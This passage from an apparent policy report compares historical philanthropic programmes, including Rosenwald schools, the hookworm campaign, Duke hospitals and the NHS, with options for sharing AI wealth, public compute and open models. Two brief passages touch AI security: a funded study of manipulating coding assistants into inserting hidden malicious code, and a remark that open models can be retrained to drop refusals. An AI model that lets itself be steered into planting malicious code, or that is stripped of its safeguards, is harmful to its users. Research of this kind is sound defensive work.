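Rosenwald paid only where local people and the county put in at least as much. His share was about 25% of the cost of the earliest schools and 10 to 15% in the program's last five years. Black families gave about $4.7 million, slightly more than Rosenwald's fund did, although they already paid taxes that went largely to white schools. The Children's Defense Fund's *Remembering the Rosenwald Schools* mentions a former slave who gave his life savings of $38.

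The fund concentrated on buildings, desks and blackboards because white officials could easily divert cash to white schools. It also withheld its final payment until a building and its furniture met its standards. So another advantage a service can have over money is that it's harder to steal.

Aaronson and Mazumder matched the Rosenwald Fund's index cards to census and army records. They compared children of different ages in the same county, since the older ones had left school before the new building opened, and used rural white and urban Black children as further comparison groups. Having a Rosenwald school place for every rural Black child in a county, rather than none, added more than a year of schooling. Most counties had far fewer places, so the average gain was smaller, but it accounts for close to 40% of the narrowing of the gap between Black and white schooling in the South among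 people born between 1910 and 1925. Scores on an army test rose by 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations, compared with a gap of about 1.1 between Black and white recruits. Aaronson and Mazumder estimate a real return of 7 to 9% a year on the full cost of building and maintaining the schools.

Aaronson and Mazumder found no sign in the earlier data that communities able to raise the money would have done well anyway. Black attendance had been slightly lower, and had risen no faster, in the counties that got schools first. Their test score data are narrower, covering only men who joined the army and took the test in 1943.

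About two-thirds of the gain in schooling came from children who would have gone to school anyway but now stayed longer. This suggests that better schools mattered more than extra places. However, the schools left segregation in place, and some of the public money they received would probably have gone to other Black schools otherwise.

### The hookworm campaign

In 1909 John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million for a campaign against hookworm in eleven Southern states. Hookworm larvae enter the body through the skin, usually on bare feet, and the adult worms feed on blood in the intestine. This causes anaemia and can slow a child's development. Surveys found worms in about 40% of rural Southern children. The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission, which ran the campaign until 1914, paid for state directors and their staff. It also organised temporary clinics, usually open for six weeks, where people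 could get tested and treated and see the worms. Counties had to pay the clinics' local costs.

The best-known estimate of the hookworm campaign's benefits comes from the economist Hoyt Bleakley's 2007 paper, *Disease and Development*. It compared areas with many infected children to areas with few, before and after the campaign. School attendance rose faster where hookworm had been common, and the estimates implied that growing up infected reduced a person's adult wages by about 40%.

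Roodman (2018), in *Comment*, reached a different conclusion after rebuilding the data, because Bleakley's own files no longer existed. Roodman's census samples were about 100 times as large in total, according to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that employed Roodman. They showed that areas with more hookworm had been catching up since around 1880, thirty years before the campaign, and did not clearly speed up when it arrived. If the gap in attendance had shrunk by two percentage points every decade since 1880, for example, a researcher comparing 1910 with 1920 would find a two-point gain and credit it to the clinics, even if they had done nothing.

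Roodman's result makes the claim of large gains in schooling and income look weak, but it does not show that treatment was useless to the people who received it. In *Unhooking the Past*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher offer some newer evidence of a health benefit. Among men born after 1910, those from counties where the campaign treated many more people (one standard deviation more) lived about 1.3 months longer. The effect was larger in counties that also had Rosenwald schools. They found no clear benefit for people who were already children when the campaign began, the group that should have gained most directly. The study covers only men who died between 1975 and 2005, so it leaves out everyone who died young.

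The campaign reached counties unevenly. By its end, 99% of counties in North Carolina had paid for clinics, compared with 43 of 75 in Arkansas and about a quarter in five other states, according to *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* (Elman, Feltey and colleagues, 2024). The clinics treated Black and white patients, but the commission hired no Black doctors, although qualified candidates were available. Treatment couldn't stop people without safe toilets from catching worms again. *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children* cites a 2017 study in rural Alabama that detected hookworm in 19 of 55 stool samples.

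### The Duke Endowment's hospitals

James B. Duke, who had made a fortune in tobacco and electricity, created the Duke Endowment in 1924 to support hospitals and other causes in North and South Carolina. *The Gift of a Lifetime* (Hollingsworth, Karbownik and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Endowment promised North Carolina's hospitals more than $3.3 million for buildings and equipment between 1927 and 1942, about $53 million in 2017 prices. It promised money to 65 hospitals, 59 of which had received some by 1942. Only nonprofits qualified, so some commercial hospitals became nonprofits. The Endowment typically also asked a hospital to keep proper accounts, let only licensed doctors operate, and accept visits that amounted to inspections.

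Hollingsworth and colleagues compared changes in counties after the Endowment first promised them money with changes in counties without a promise. Infant deaths fell by 7.5% overall, by 13.6% among Black infants and by 4.7% among white infants. Well-trained doctors per birth rose by 60%. Nonprofit beds per birth increased by 70% while commercial beds fell by 61%, so part of the apparent growth was a change of ownership.

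The hospitals became more useful as medicine improved. Sulfa drugs, the first widely effective medicines against bacterial infection, arrived in 1937. In places where infectious disease had been worst, the Endowment's support then reduced infant deaths by roughly three times as much as before. The drugs were available everywhere, but they seem to have saved more lives where a good hospital could use them.

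Hollingsworth and colleagues put the cost at $17,092 (in 2017 prices) for each infant life saved. This counts only the Endowment's payments to hospitals, not what local people paid to build and run them, but it also leaves out benefits to adults. The Endowment did not choose counties at random, though infant deaths had previously followed similar trends in the counties it funded and those it did not. Death records gave the baby's place of birth, which may not have been where the family lived.

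About three-quarters of the money went to hospitals that accepted both Black and white patients, usually in separate wards. The historian Vanessa Gamble, whom Hollingsworth and colleagues quote, found that Black communities often lost control of their hospitals. At Lincoln Hospital, for example, the Endowment made Black doctors operate under white surgeons and replaced the Black superintendent with a white manager.

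### Colleges paid for with Indigenous land

The American government used land instead of cash to create colleges. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave each state 30,000 acres for each of its members of Congress. The state could sell the land, but it had to invest the proceeds permanently and spend the income on a college that taught agriculture and engineering, among other subjects. It had to open the college within five years and pay for the buildings with other money.

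Many states sold their land rights quickly, when the market was full of cheap land, and got less than a dollar an acre. Ezra Cornell instead bought New York's rights and held on to pine forests in Wisconsin until timber became valuable. This eventually earned Cornell University about $5 million, but the university nearly ran out of money while it waited.

The land came from Indigenous nations. In *Land-Grab Universities* (2020), a High Country News investigation, Robert Lee and Tristan Ahtone traced almost 11 million acres to nearly 250 tribes and communities. The government had paid them less than $400,000, or under four cents an acre, and had paid nothing for more than a quarter of the parcels. By the early twentieth century, sales of the land had raised about $17.7 million for the colleges.

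Economists have measured how the colleges affected the areas around them. In *Research Proximity and Productivity* (2019), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the agricultural research stations that an 1887 law added to the colleges. Farmland near a new station became more productive for about twenty years before the advantage faded. In *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?* (2023), Michael Andrews compared counties that won a new college with finalists that narrowly missed out. The winning counties produced 62% more patents a year, though some of the inventors might have worked elsewhere if the college had not opened. The study also covers several kinds of college, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of the land-grant programme.

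None of these estimates subtracts what the tribes lost. Black students also gained little at first, because Southern colleges would not admit them. A second Morrill Act in 1890 required states to admit Black students or pay for separate colleges. Southern states chose separate colleges and gave them much less money than the white ones.

### Britain takes over its hospitals

Before 1948, about two-fifths of the hospitals in England and Wales were charities, known as voluntary hospitals. Many were old and respected, but they were located where rich people had chosen to fund them. By the late 1930s, they got more money from patients and insurance-like contribution schemes than from donations. Local councils ran most of the other hospitals.

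On 5 July 1948 the new National Health Service took over 1,143 voluntary hospitals and 1,545 council hospitals and made treatment free to everyone. Aneurin Bevan, the minister responsible, had called it "repugnant to a civilised community" for hospitals to rely on charity. National taxes covered nearly all the costs, so no town had to raise its own share. Teaching hospitals' endowments passed to their new governing boards, while other hospitals' endowments went into a common fund that the health service shared out between regions. A gift to one town's hospital could therefore help another town, which was fairer between places but went against some donors' wishes.

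The effect of the National Health Service on infant deaths is hard to measure because the service began across the whole country on the same day, leaving no region for comparison. In England and Wales, infant deaths fell from about 57 per 1,000 births in 1940 to 41 in 1947 and 30 in 1950. The average yearly fall was just over two deaths per 1,000 births from 1940 to 1947 and nearly four over the next three years. But penicillin also became widely available in those years, and much of the later drop came between 1947 and 1948, although the service existed for only half of 1948. In a 2018 working paper, Melanie Lührmann and Tanya Wilson partly addressed the measurement problem by comparing babies born shortly before and after the start date. They found that infant deaths fell, especially in poorer families.

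Demand for Britain's National Health Service quickly exceeded official estimates, and the government introduced charges for dentures and spectacles in 1951 and for prescriptions in 1952. The service had also inherited its hospitals, and for decades it mostly set budgets according to where they already stood, so regions that had attracted rich donors a century earlier kept getting more money. A new formula began to correct this only in the late 1970s.

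### Matching can miss the poorest places

The six programmes differed most in what they asked of local people and in who paid once the doors had opened.

| Programme | What local people had to provide | Who paid the running costs | Main groups left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie libraries | A site and a yearly library budget | Towns | Towns that refused the tax; Black readers in much of the South |
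| Rosenwald schools | Money, land, labour and public funds | Mostly counties and states | Communities that could not raise their share |
| Hookworm campaign | County money for clinics | Counties, for a few weeks | Counties that could not or would not pay; Black doctors |
| Duke hospitals | A nonprofit hospital and better management | Hospitals, with a subsidy for poor patients | Black doctors and managers |
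| Land-grant colleges | Buildings, within five years | Land endowments, then federal and state budgets | The tribes that lost the land; Black students |
| National Health Service | Nothing | National taxpayers | Regions with few hospitals |

By matching a donor's grant, a local government shows that it wants the service enough to pay for it, and local people gain a reason to defend the service later. Matching also makes the donor's money go further. But a dollar-for-dollar match is much harder for a poor place to meet than for a rich one. If a school costs $2,000 and the donor pays half, a county with $1 million of taxable property can raise its $1,000 with a 0.1% tax, while a county with $100,000 needs a 1% tax.

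The evidence that this shut out poor places is mixed. Elman and colleagues conclude that the hookworm campaign did less in counties that were poorer or more hostile to public health. Aaronson and Mazumder found letters in the Rosenwald archive from communities that had tried and failed to raise their share. But they also found that, across the South, Black families' earlier literacy and jobs did not predict which counties got schools. Counties with better-educated white residents were more likely to get schools early, perhaps because Booker T. Washington avoided places where white people might attack the project. Gifts of land and labour also let some poor communities take part.

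Missing the poorest places matters more if they would have gained the most. Aaronson and Mazumder found the largest gains in the counties where slaves had once made up the largest share of the population. A donor can keep the benefits of matching by asking every county for the same tax rate instead of the same sum. In the example above, the poorer county would raise $100 and the donor would pay $1,900. The donor could fund fewer schools, but it would no longer give the most help to the counties that needed it least.

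When officials refuse to pay because they don't want certain people to have the service, easing the matching requirement won't persuade them. A donor could instead pay a local association directly, as long as the association can own a building and hire staff. Elman and colleagues describe several Black organisations that did such work with little outside money. The Atlanta Neighborhood Union, for example, opened a health clinic in 1915, and by 1930 thousands of people relied on its clinics.

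### Who pays after the opening

Donors like to pay for buildings, which are visible and have a fixed price. Staff and repairs cost more in the end. Carnegie made a good attempt to deal with this by requiring towns to promise 10% of his grant each year to run the library, but the rule fixed their contribution in dollars. American prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a town that kept paying $1,000 a year on a $10,000 grant could buy only about half as many books and librarians' hours by 1920. A promise linked to prices, or to the number of people using the service, would have worked better.

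James Duke's endowment dealt with running costs more directly. Besides paying for buildings, it could give hospitals up to a dollar a day for each patient they treated who couldn't pay. This gave hospitals some reason to accept poor patients after they had spent the building grant. The endowment's staff also advised hospitals on management, and one of its own officials thought the advice was probably worth more than the money.

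The hookworm campaign had the weakest arrangement. A clinic that closed after six weeks could cure the people who came, but it could not build toilets or treat the same children when they caught worms again. The commission hoped the new state health boards would do both, and some tried, but many counties did not want to pay.

### Donor money as a trial

Donors achieved most when a government later copied or took over what they had started. The Duke Endowment's work became a model for the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, which used federal money to build hospitals throughout the country. Congress gave poorer states more money per person, which reduced the main problem with matching. But Congress also copied the South's segregation by letting states plan separate hospitals for Black and white patients. A federal appeals court struck down that part of the law in 1963, after Black doctors, dentists and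 patients sued two hospitals in Greensboro, North Carolina.

A trial is most useful when people can tell whether it succeeded. Rosenwald and Duke kept records that let economists measure the results eighty years later, far too late to help the governments that had to decide. The hookworm campaign counted lectures and clinic visits and published photographs of crowds, but none of this could show whether children learned more or earned more, and scholars still disagree about whether they did.

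When government takes over a service, the public gains stable funding and a vote on how to spend it, but the service may lose its freedom to try new things or to serve unpopular groups. In Britain, the takeover of the voluntary hospitals also ended the local committees through which many working people had helped to run them. But those hospitals could not realistically have treated everyone free of charge, and a national budget made that possible.

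Brookings' *Foundations in the United States* describes how American foundations lost much of their influence after the Second World War, as public spending on health and education rose sharply. This was partly a sign of success, since governments were now paying for things foundations had funded. Because public spending is now so large, a modern foundation can rarely expect to transform a whole service by itself.

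### What carries over to AI wealth

An AI fund would probably do most good where a basic service is missing, because adding to an existing service usually achieves less than providing the first one. *The Returns to Public Library Investment* (Gilpin, Karger and Nencka, 2024) found that spending at least $200 per student on American library buildings and equipment raised reading scores in nearby schools by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. The gain from Rosenwald schools was at least five times as large, though the comparison is loose because the tests and the sums of money differ.

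The sulfa drug result is relevant to distributing AI tools. Software that recognises pneumonia on an X-ray will save few lives in a district with no X-ray machine and nobody to give antibiotics. A fund might do better to pay for a nurse and equipment first and add the software later. If AI can eventually do most of a doctor's work, the shortage of trained staff will matter less than it did in 1927, but patients will still need medicines, beds and, until robots can do the job, people to operate the machines.

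Running costs will matter as much as they did for Carnegie. Suppose a fund gives a thousand schools free AI tutoring for three years. In the fourth year, each school must find the money, persuade the fund to continue or go back to the old lessons. The fund could settle this in advance, for example by agreeing with the state that public money will take over if pupils' scores rise by a certain amount. It could also choose the first schools by lottery from all those that qualify. Carnegie and Rosenwald did not do this, so economists have had to work hard to separate the effect of the grants from the characteristics of the places that applied.

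Whether government will take over a donor's programme depends more on the period. Before the First World War, American governments at all levels spent less than a tenth of national income. They now spend more than a third, so they have less room to expand. If AI also shrinks wages and the taxes on them, a state might welcome a successful trial but be unable to afford the full programme. An AI fund should therefore consider whether the government will have the money, as well as whether it likes the idea.

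Even the largest funds are small beside modern public services. Spending 5% of the OpenAI Foundation's estimated wealth each year would provide about $13 billion annually. American public schools spend roughly $900 billion a year, so that would increase their budgets by about 1.5%, which would hardly be noticeable if spread evenly. The Foundation could still pay for several large trials, or for a service in a poorer country where $13 billion is a much larger part of the health or education budget.

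The historical record probably makes donors look more successful than they were. Economists can study Rosenwald's schools because Fisk University kept the fund's index cards, and Duke's hospitals because the Endowment published yearly reports. A clinic that closed after two years may have left no records to study. Some studies partly avoid this problem. Hollingsworth and colleagues include every county that was promised money, even where the hospital never received it, and Berkes and Nencka use towns that never built their library. But this works only for programmes that lasted long enough to keep good records. Rosenwald's fund also tried building urban high schools in the late 1920s, but it gave up after five, and few people now remember them.

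## Public access to AI models and computing power

Carnegie's libraries let people read books they could not afford to buy. An institution could share AI in a similar way, by giving people access to a model (the trained program that answers questions and carries out tasks) or to compute (the computing power that trains and runs models). A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then copy it for almost nothing. But each use takes computing power, so a free model is only useful to people with access to a machine that can run it.

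| Design | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing centre, such as the US National AI Research Resource | Governments, universities and companies that lend capacity | Taxpayers and corporate donors | Officials and reviewers, who choose among applications |
| Public open model, such as Switzerland's Apertus | Public universities, which let anyone copy it | Taxpayers for training, users for running it | Nobody, since anyone can download it |
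| Personal allowance, such as Sam Altman's "universal basic compute" | Probably AI companies | Not settled | Everyone gets an equal amount |
| Free or subsidised commercial AI, such as OpenAI's "Right to AI" | The company | Paying customers, investors or taxpayers | Mostly the company |

### Computing centres for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free access to computing power. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, started it as a pilot in 2024. Most of the resources NAIRR provides come from contributors, and NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million in credits and accounts, and Anthropic offered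 ten climate researchers access to Claude.

According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. NSF's earlier *NAIRR at 2 years* also counts 6,000 students. One team, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, used the computing time to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Companies that sell coding assistants have less reason to publish research like this.

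NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). That money covers organisation, services and coordination, so most of the computing power must still come from elsewhere. A separate $100 million programme will support regional centres, starting with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF's budget is uncertain. The agency received $8.75 billion for 2026, but for 2027 President Trump requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

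These sums are tiny compared with what a leading company spends. Outside partners' pledges to the pilot total about $57 million, counting only those with a dollar value. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about $57 million every half a day. AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) puts NSF's yearly spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million, which is less than Anthropic spends in a week. The comparison is rough because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. But a public programme of this size can only support academic studies, and could not train a rival to the leading models or answer the general public's questions.

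A 2025 California law, SB 53, asks the state to design a public computing centre called CalCompute, which has no computers yet. The law revived a plan from a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026, so an independent group formed the planning consortium with the responsible agency's approval (StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026)). Its report, due on 1 January 2027, will show which institutions have computing power and which still need it.

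In November 2026 the agency recommended funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. If those fees came to $100 million a year and the surcharge were 10%, CalCompute would get $10 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in a little over two hours. A surcharge would also make safety checks more expensive, which would discourage developers from buying them if they can choose how many to buy.

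California is also buying commercial AI. In June, Governor Newsom announced that state agencies could use Claude at half price. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some of the state's colleges are setting up data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT while continuing to work with commercial providers.

### A model that anyone can copy

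Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and left out websites that had opted out of AI training. They published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), the training code and instructions for rebuilding the training data. Anyone, including businesses, may use the model for free.

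Swiss taxpayers paid to create the model, but nobody has promised to pay for its use. The larger version has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. The smaller version, with 8 billion, fits on a good laptop. People who want the larger one must rent a machine or find someone to run it for them. A nonprofit project called Public AI runs the larger one free of charge, but it relies on donated computing power.

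Training a model like Apertus is affordable for a rich country. The Swiss team estimated that the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $22 million, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in five hours. But Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out, and closing that gap would cost far more. The Swiss supercomputer has a little over 10,000 advanced chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped AI chips with nearly 200 times the Swiss machine's computing power in the third quarter of 2026.

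Companies also publish open models, some stronger than Apertus, so a public model has to offer something theirs don't. A hospital or court may need to know what data a model was trained on, which most companies keep secret. Companies also leave a gap in small languages, which bring in few customers. The United States is funding open models for science for a similar reason. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is building them with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on.

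### What a compute allowance would be worth

Sam Altman suggested universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Instead of a basic income, everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in 2025, he imagined giving every person on Earth a trillion tokens. Universal basic compute is still only an idea, with no agreed source of funds and nobody in charge of it.

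The value of such an allowance depends on how the scheme defines it. Suppose an AI task costs $1 today and the price falls 13-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for recent years:

| Yearly allowance | Value now | Value in two years | Tasks it buys in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | $100 | $0.59 | 100 |
| A $100 credit | $100 | $100 | 16,900 |
| A fixed share of all AI computing power | Its share of what that power earns | The same share of what it earns then | Depends on total capacity |

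A fixed number of tasks or tokens soon loses nearly all its monetary value as prices fall, though it remains just as useful for the same work. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the trillion tokens Altman proposed for each person would cost $1 million, and the bill for eight billion people would be almost 70 times the world's yearly output. If prices then fell 13-fold a year for three years, the same tokens would cost about $455 a person. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how rich the scheme would make anyone.

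A share of total computing capacity becomes more valuable if computing power becomes the scarce resource that Growiec and colleagues expect. Suppose AI computing earns $1 trillion a year and the American public is entitled to a tenth of it. Each person's share would be worth about $290 a year, rising to about $1,460 if the total grew to $5 trillion. But a public wealth fund that owned a tenth of the data centres would give people much the same benefit, and it could pay them in dollars.

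If people are allowed to sell their computing allowance, many will. Someone who has no use for $100 of computing would sell it to a broker for $95, and the scheme would become a cash dividend minus the broker's fee. Sellers might also get a poor price, because only large companies could buy and use so much capacity at once. Many Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers also got a poor price.

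A ban on selling would cause a different problem, because people who already use AI heavily would gain most. With an allowance of $20 of AI use a month, someone who already pays $20 for a subscription could cancel it and be $20 better off, as if they had received cash. Someone who would use only $5 worth would leave the other $15 unused. AI use is very uneven, and OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user.

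Compute could be better than cash in two situations. If demand exceeds supply and companies ration their services, a guaranteed allowance gets someone an answer that money might not. A company with chips idle at night might also donate more computing than it would ever give in dollars, because giving away that time costs it little more than the electricity. Neither situation requires a permanent allowance for everyone, and recipients would depend on a supplier that can set the terms of use or close an account, whereas cash would leave them free to change supplier.

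### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

Companies already offer much AI for free. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of policy, said that most of the company's users were on free versions. Lehane compared AI to electricity and clean water and proposed making useful free tools widely available, along with training and the freedom to move one's data to another provider. The proposal excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

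In its April 2026 policy paper, which also suggested a public wealth fund, OpenAI asked governments to treat access to AI as they had treated access to electricity and the internet, including by subsidising it. OpenAI is also funding research on the idea, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* says that ECIPE, a European think tank, will develop a practical framework for a "Right to AI". The proposal does not yet require any government to provide anything. A legal right would need to specify which model people get, how much they may use it and whom they can sue if they are refused access.

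Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objects that the plan would have governments pay to expand OpenAI's market. Salvaggio adds that OpenAI opposed the 2024 California bill that would have created CalCompute, but acknowledges that the company may have disliked other parts of the bill, such as its safety rules, or objected to a single state regulating AI. Still, OpenAI has a stronger commercial interest in subsidies for AI services than in public computing centres that people could use instead.

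Paying for a $20 monthly AI subscription for all 342 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year, before any discount. Much of that money would replace what people already spend or cover a service they now get free.

American internet subsidies show how a narrower scheme might work. Since the late 1990s a programme called E-Rate has covered between 20% and 90% of the cost of internet connections for schools and libraries, with the biggest discounts for the poorest areas. This avoids the flaw in Carnegie's matching rule, which required the same proportion from rich and poor towns. A charge on telecoms companies, which they usually pass on to customers, funds E-Rate. A later programme took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of 23 million households, but it relied on a single grant from Congress and closed in 2024 when the money ran out. A right to AI could also end suddenly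 if it depended on one appropriation or one company's generosity.

### How far falling prices will spread AI

Public access programs are unnecessary if AI becomes so cheap that almost everyone can afford it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) examined the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do this for 0.04 cents a question.

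Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one. At even the slowest of these rates, a $20 service would cost less than $1 after three years.

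The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level. Roodman and Bye estimate that it initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to less than fivefold a year after two years. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, who commented on their article, asked how much of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss. If investors stop covering those losses, prices could rise for a while, although better chips and software would keep pushing costs down.

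If prices fall 13-fold each year, $10 would buy next year what costs $130 today. Poorer users would get the same abilities as richer ones about a year later. People who own a good graphics card may not have to pay a provider. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on such a card were a year or less behind the leading models.

For many purposes, getting the best AI model a year late hardly matters. A student learning algebra or a patient trying to understand a prescription would gain little from having it sooner. The delay matters more when people compete. If a landlord's lawyers use this year's strongest model and the tenant has last year's, the tenant may lose a case that both sides would have argued equally well without AI. Lower prices never remove this gap, because companies keep releasing stronger models at new high prices,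 and a subsidy for basic AI wouldn't remove it either. Legal aid, or a rule giving both sides access to the same system, would address it more directly.

Cheap AI does little for people who can't get online or don't know what to ask. About one in five American adults had no broadband subscription at home in 2024. A fund with $10 million for a rural county might therefore help residents more by paying for internet connections and a trained librarian than by buying AI subscriptions. Poorer countries have larger gaps in electricity and internet access.

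Publicly funded research has the best claim to public computing power. A biologist may be able to buy answers cheaply from a commercial model, but a researcher who wants to train a new kind of model or study how one works internally needs many chips for weeks and full access to the model's weights. Companies do some of this research, but they choose the questions and can keep the results private. An AI company could also withdraw computing credits from a researcher who criticized it.

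That last problem also applies to NAIRR, because companies donate much of its capacity. The state could reduce its dependence by owning some of the machines and making sure its users can move their work between providers. A modest public centre or open model could also help in negotiations. For example, if Anthropic withdrew California's discount, state agencies would have more bargaining power with an adequate model they could run themselves.

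### When a model is too dangerous to publish

Open models give users the most independent access because nobody can take them back. This also makes them risky, because a university that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them if someone discovers that the model helps people plan cyberattacks or make weapons. Users can also retrain an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Publishing Apertus added little to this danger because stronger open models already existed. A public project that matched the best commercial systems would face a much harder decision about whether to publish its weights.

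A public agency could keep a model's weights private and let people use the model through a public website, with limits on dangerous requests and fuller access for approved researchers. This would be safer than releasing the weights, but users would depend on the agency instead of a company. They would need a way to appeal refusals, and limits on what the agency could record about their questions.

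Public computing can also help make commercial AI safer. In California, the November recommendations would let independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security flaws. But the most advanced models belong to companies, so the state would also have to require developers to let researchers examine them.

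## Sharing benefits between countries

Nearly all the leading AI companies are based in the United States or China, and those two governments collect most of the tax on their profits. A national fund would keep the money within one country. The Sanders bill, for example, would benefit Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

People outside the countries where AI companies are based may lose work to AI without gaining any claim on the income it produces. Countries such as Bangladesh and Vietnam grew richer by exporting goods that low-paid workers made. Anna Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, warns that companies may bring production home once machines cost less than the lowest wages. Governments in poorer countries would then have less to tax just as more people needed help. Yelizarova cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to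 world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it going to poorer countries outside China. The forecast dates from 2017, so it is a rough guide at best.

### What rich countries owe to people abroad

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 seat belt design for free.

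Some proponents of sharing AI's benefits between countries give five reasons for doing so. People have a right to essentials such as food and health care, which technology can help to supply. Sharing a powerful technology does a great deal of good. Nobody chooses the country they are born in. Every invention builds on knowledge that people in many countries accumulated over centuries. And some of the rules of the world economy have kept poor countries poor.

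Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument from rights has limits. It may cover some technologies and not others, it doesn't establish whether companies or states must act, and it seems to stop applying once people's basic needs are met. They rely on the five arguments together to support the full claim.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a well-known argument for putting citizens first in his 2005 essay *The Problem of Global Justice*. He argued that a state makes laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey, so it owes them a fair distribution of wealth that it doesn't owe to foreigners. One practical argument is that Americans live beside the data centres and pay higher utility bills. Another is that a government that sends large sums abroad may lose the next election to a party that won't.

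But Nagel also accepted that everyone owes some help to people facing starvation or easily preventable disease, wherever they live. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to that the first money from an AI windfall should help these people. They disagree about whether people abroad who already have enough to live on should get an equal share. The best argument for an equal share is probably the one from shared knowledge, since companies trained their models on writing from all over the world. That argument justifies paying people abroad something, but it doesn't show that the payments should be equal.

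### Three ways to hand out a windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three bodies that could receive money under their Windfall Clause. The successful company pays automatically in all three, but the designs differ in what happens after the payment.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would pass the money to a group of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants to the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. The experts would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. The fund would also cap how much one grant or one country could receive, to limit how much a corrupt official could steal.

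Most of this money would go to the poorest countries, where it does the most good. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people elsewhere to object, and suggest guaranteeing each country a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. If the fund divided half its money by population, a rich country with 4% of the world's people would get 2% of the total, which might be a reasonable amount to pay for its support.

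A fund this large would also run out of cheap ways to help people. At the $5,000 per life that Davidmanheim cites for the best health charities, the $488 billion a year in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would save almost 98 million lives a year. Only about 60 million people die each year from all causes. The experts would soon have to fund expensive projects, such as hospitals and power grids, whose value is harder to measure.

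The second design, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay the money out or invest it for people not yet born. They might also use it to buy the AI company, though this would return some of the money to the company's shareholders. To protect against a government seizing the assets, the clause could set up trusts in several countries and stop payments to any that became corrupt.

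The AI for Good Fund would give the money to an oversight body, which would divide it among teams working on health, the environment or infrastructure. Each team would use AI to pursue the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets for reducing poverty and other problems by 2030. Teams could hire researchers, collect data or pay for computing power. People would benefit through better services rather than cash payments.

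This is the weakest of the three designs because the tool is chosen before anyone has looked at the problem, so a district that needs mosquito nets might get software. The company could also pay partly in AI services, which it would value itself or at market prices. It could then cover $100 million of its obligation with services that cost it $20 million to provide. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow such gifts only when a team asks for them. That helps, but a team that has built its work around one company's models will probably keep asking.

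### From a trust for everyone to advice for governments

The Windfall Trust received the most follow-up work. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay the most economically vulnerable first, gradually building up to a minimum income for everyone. The institute researched the fund's legal structure, investments and payment rules. In late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

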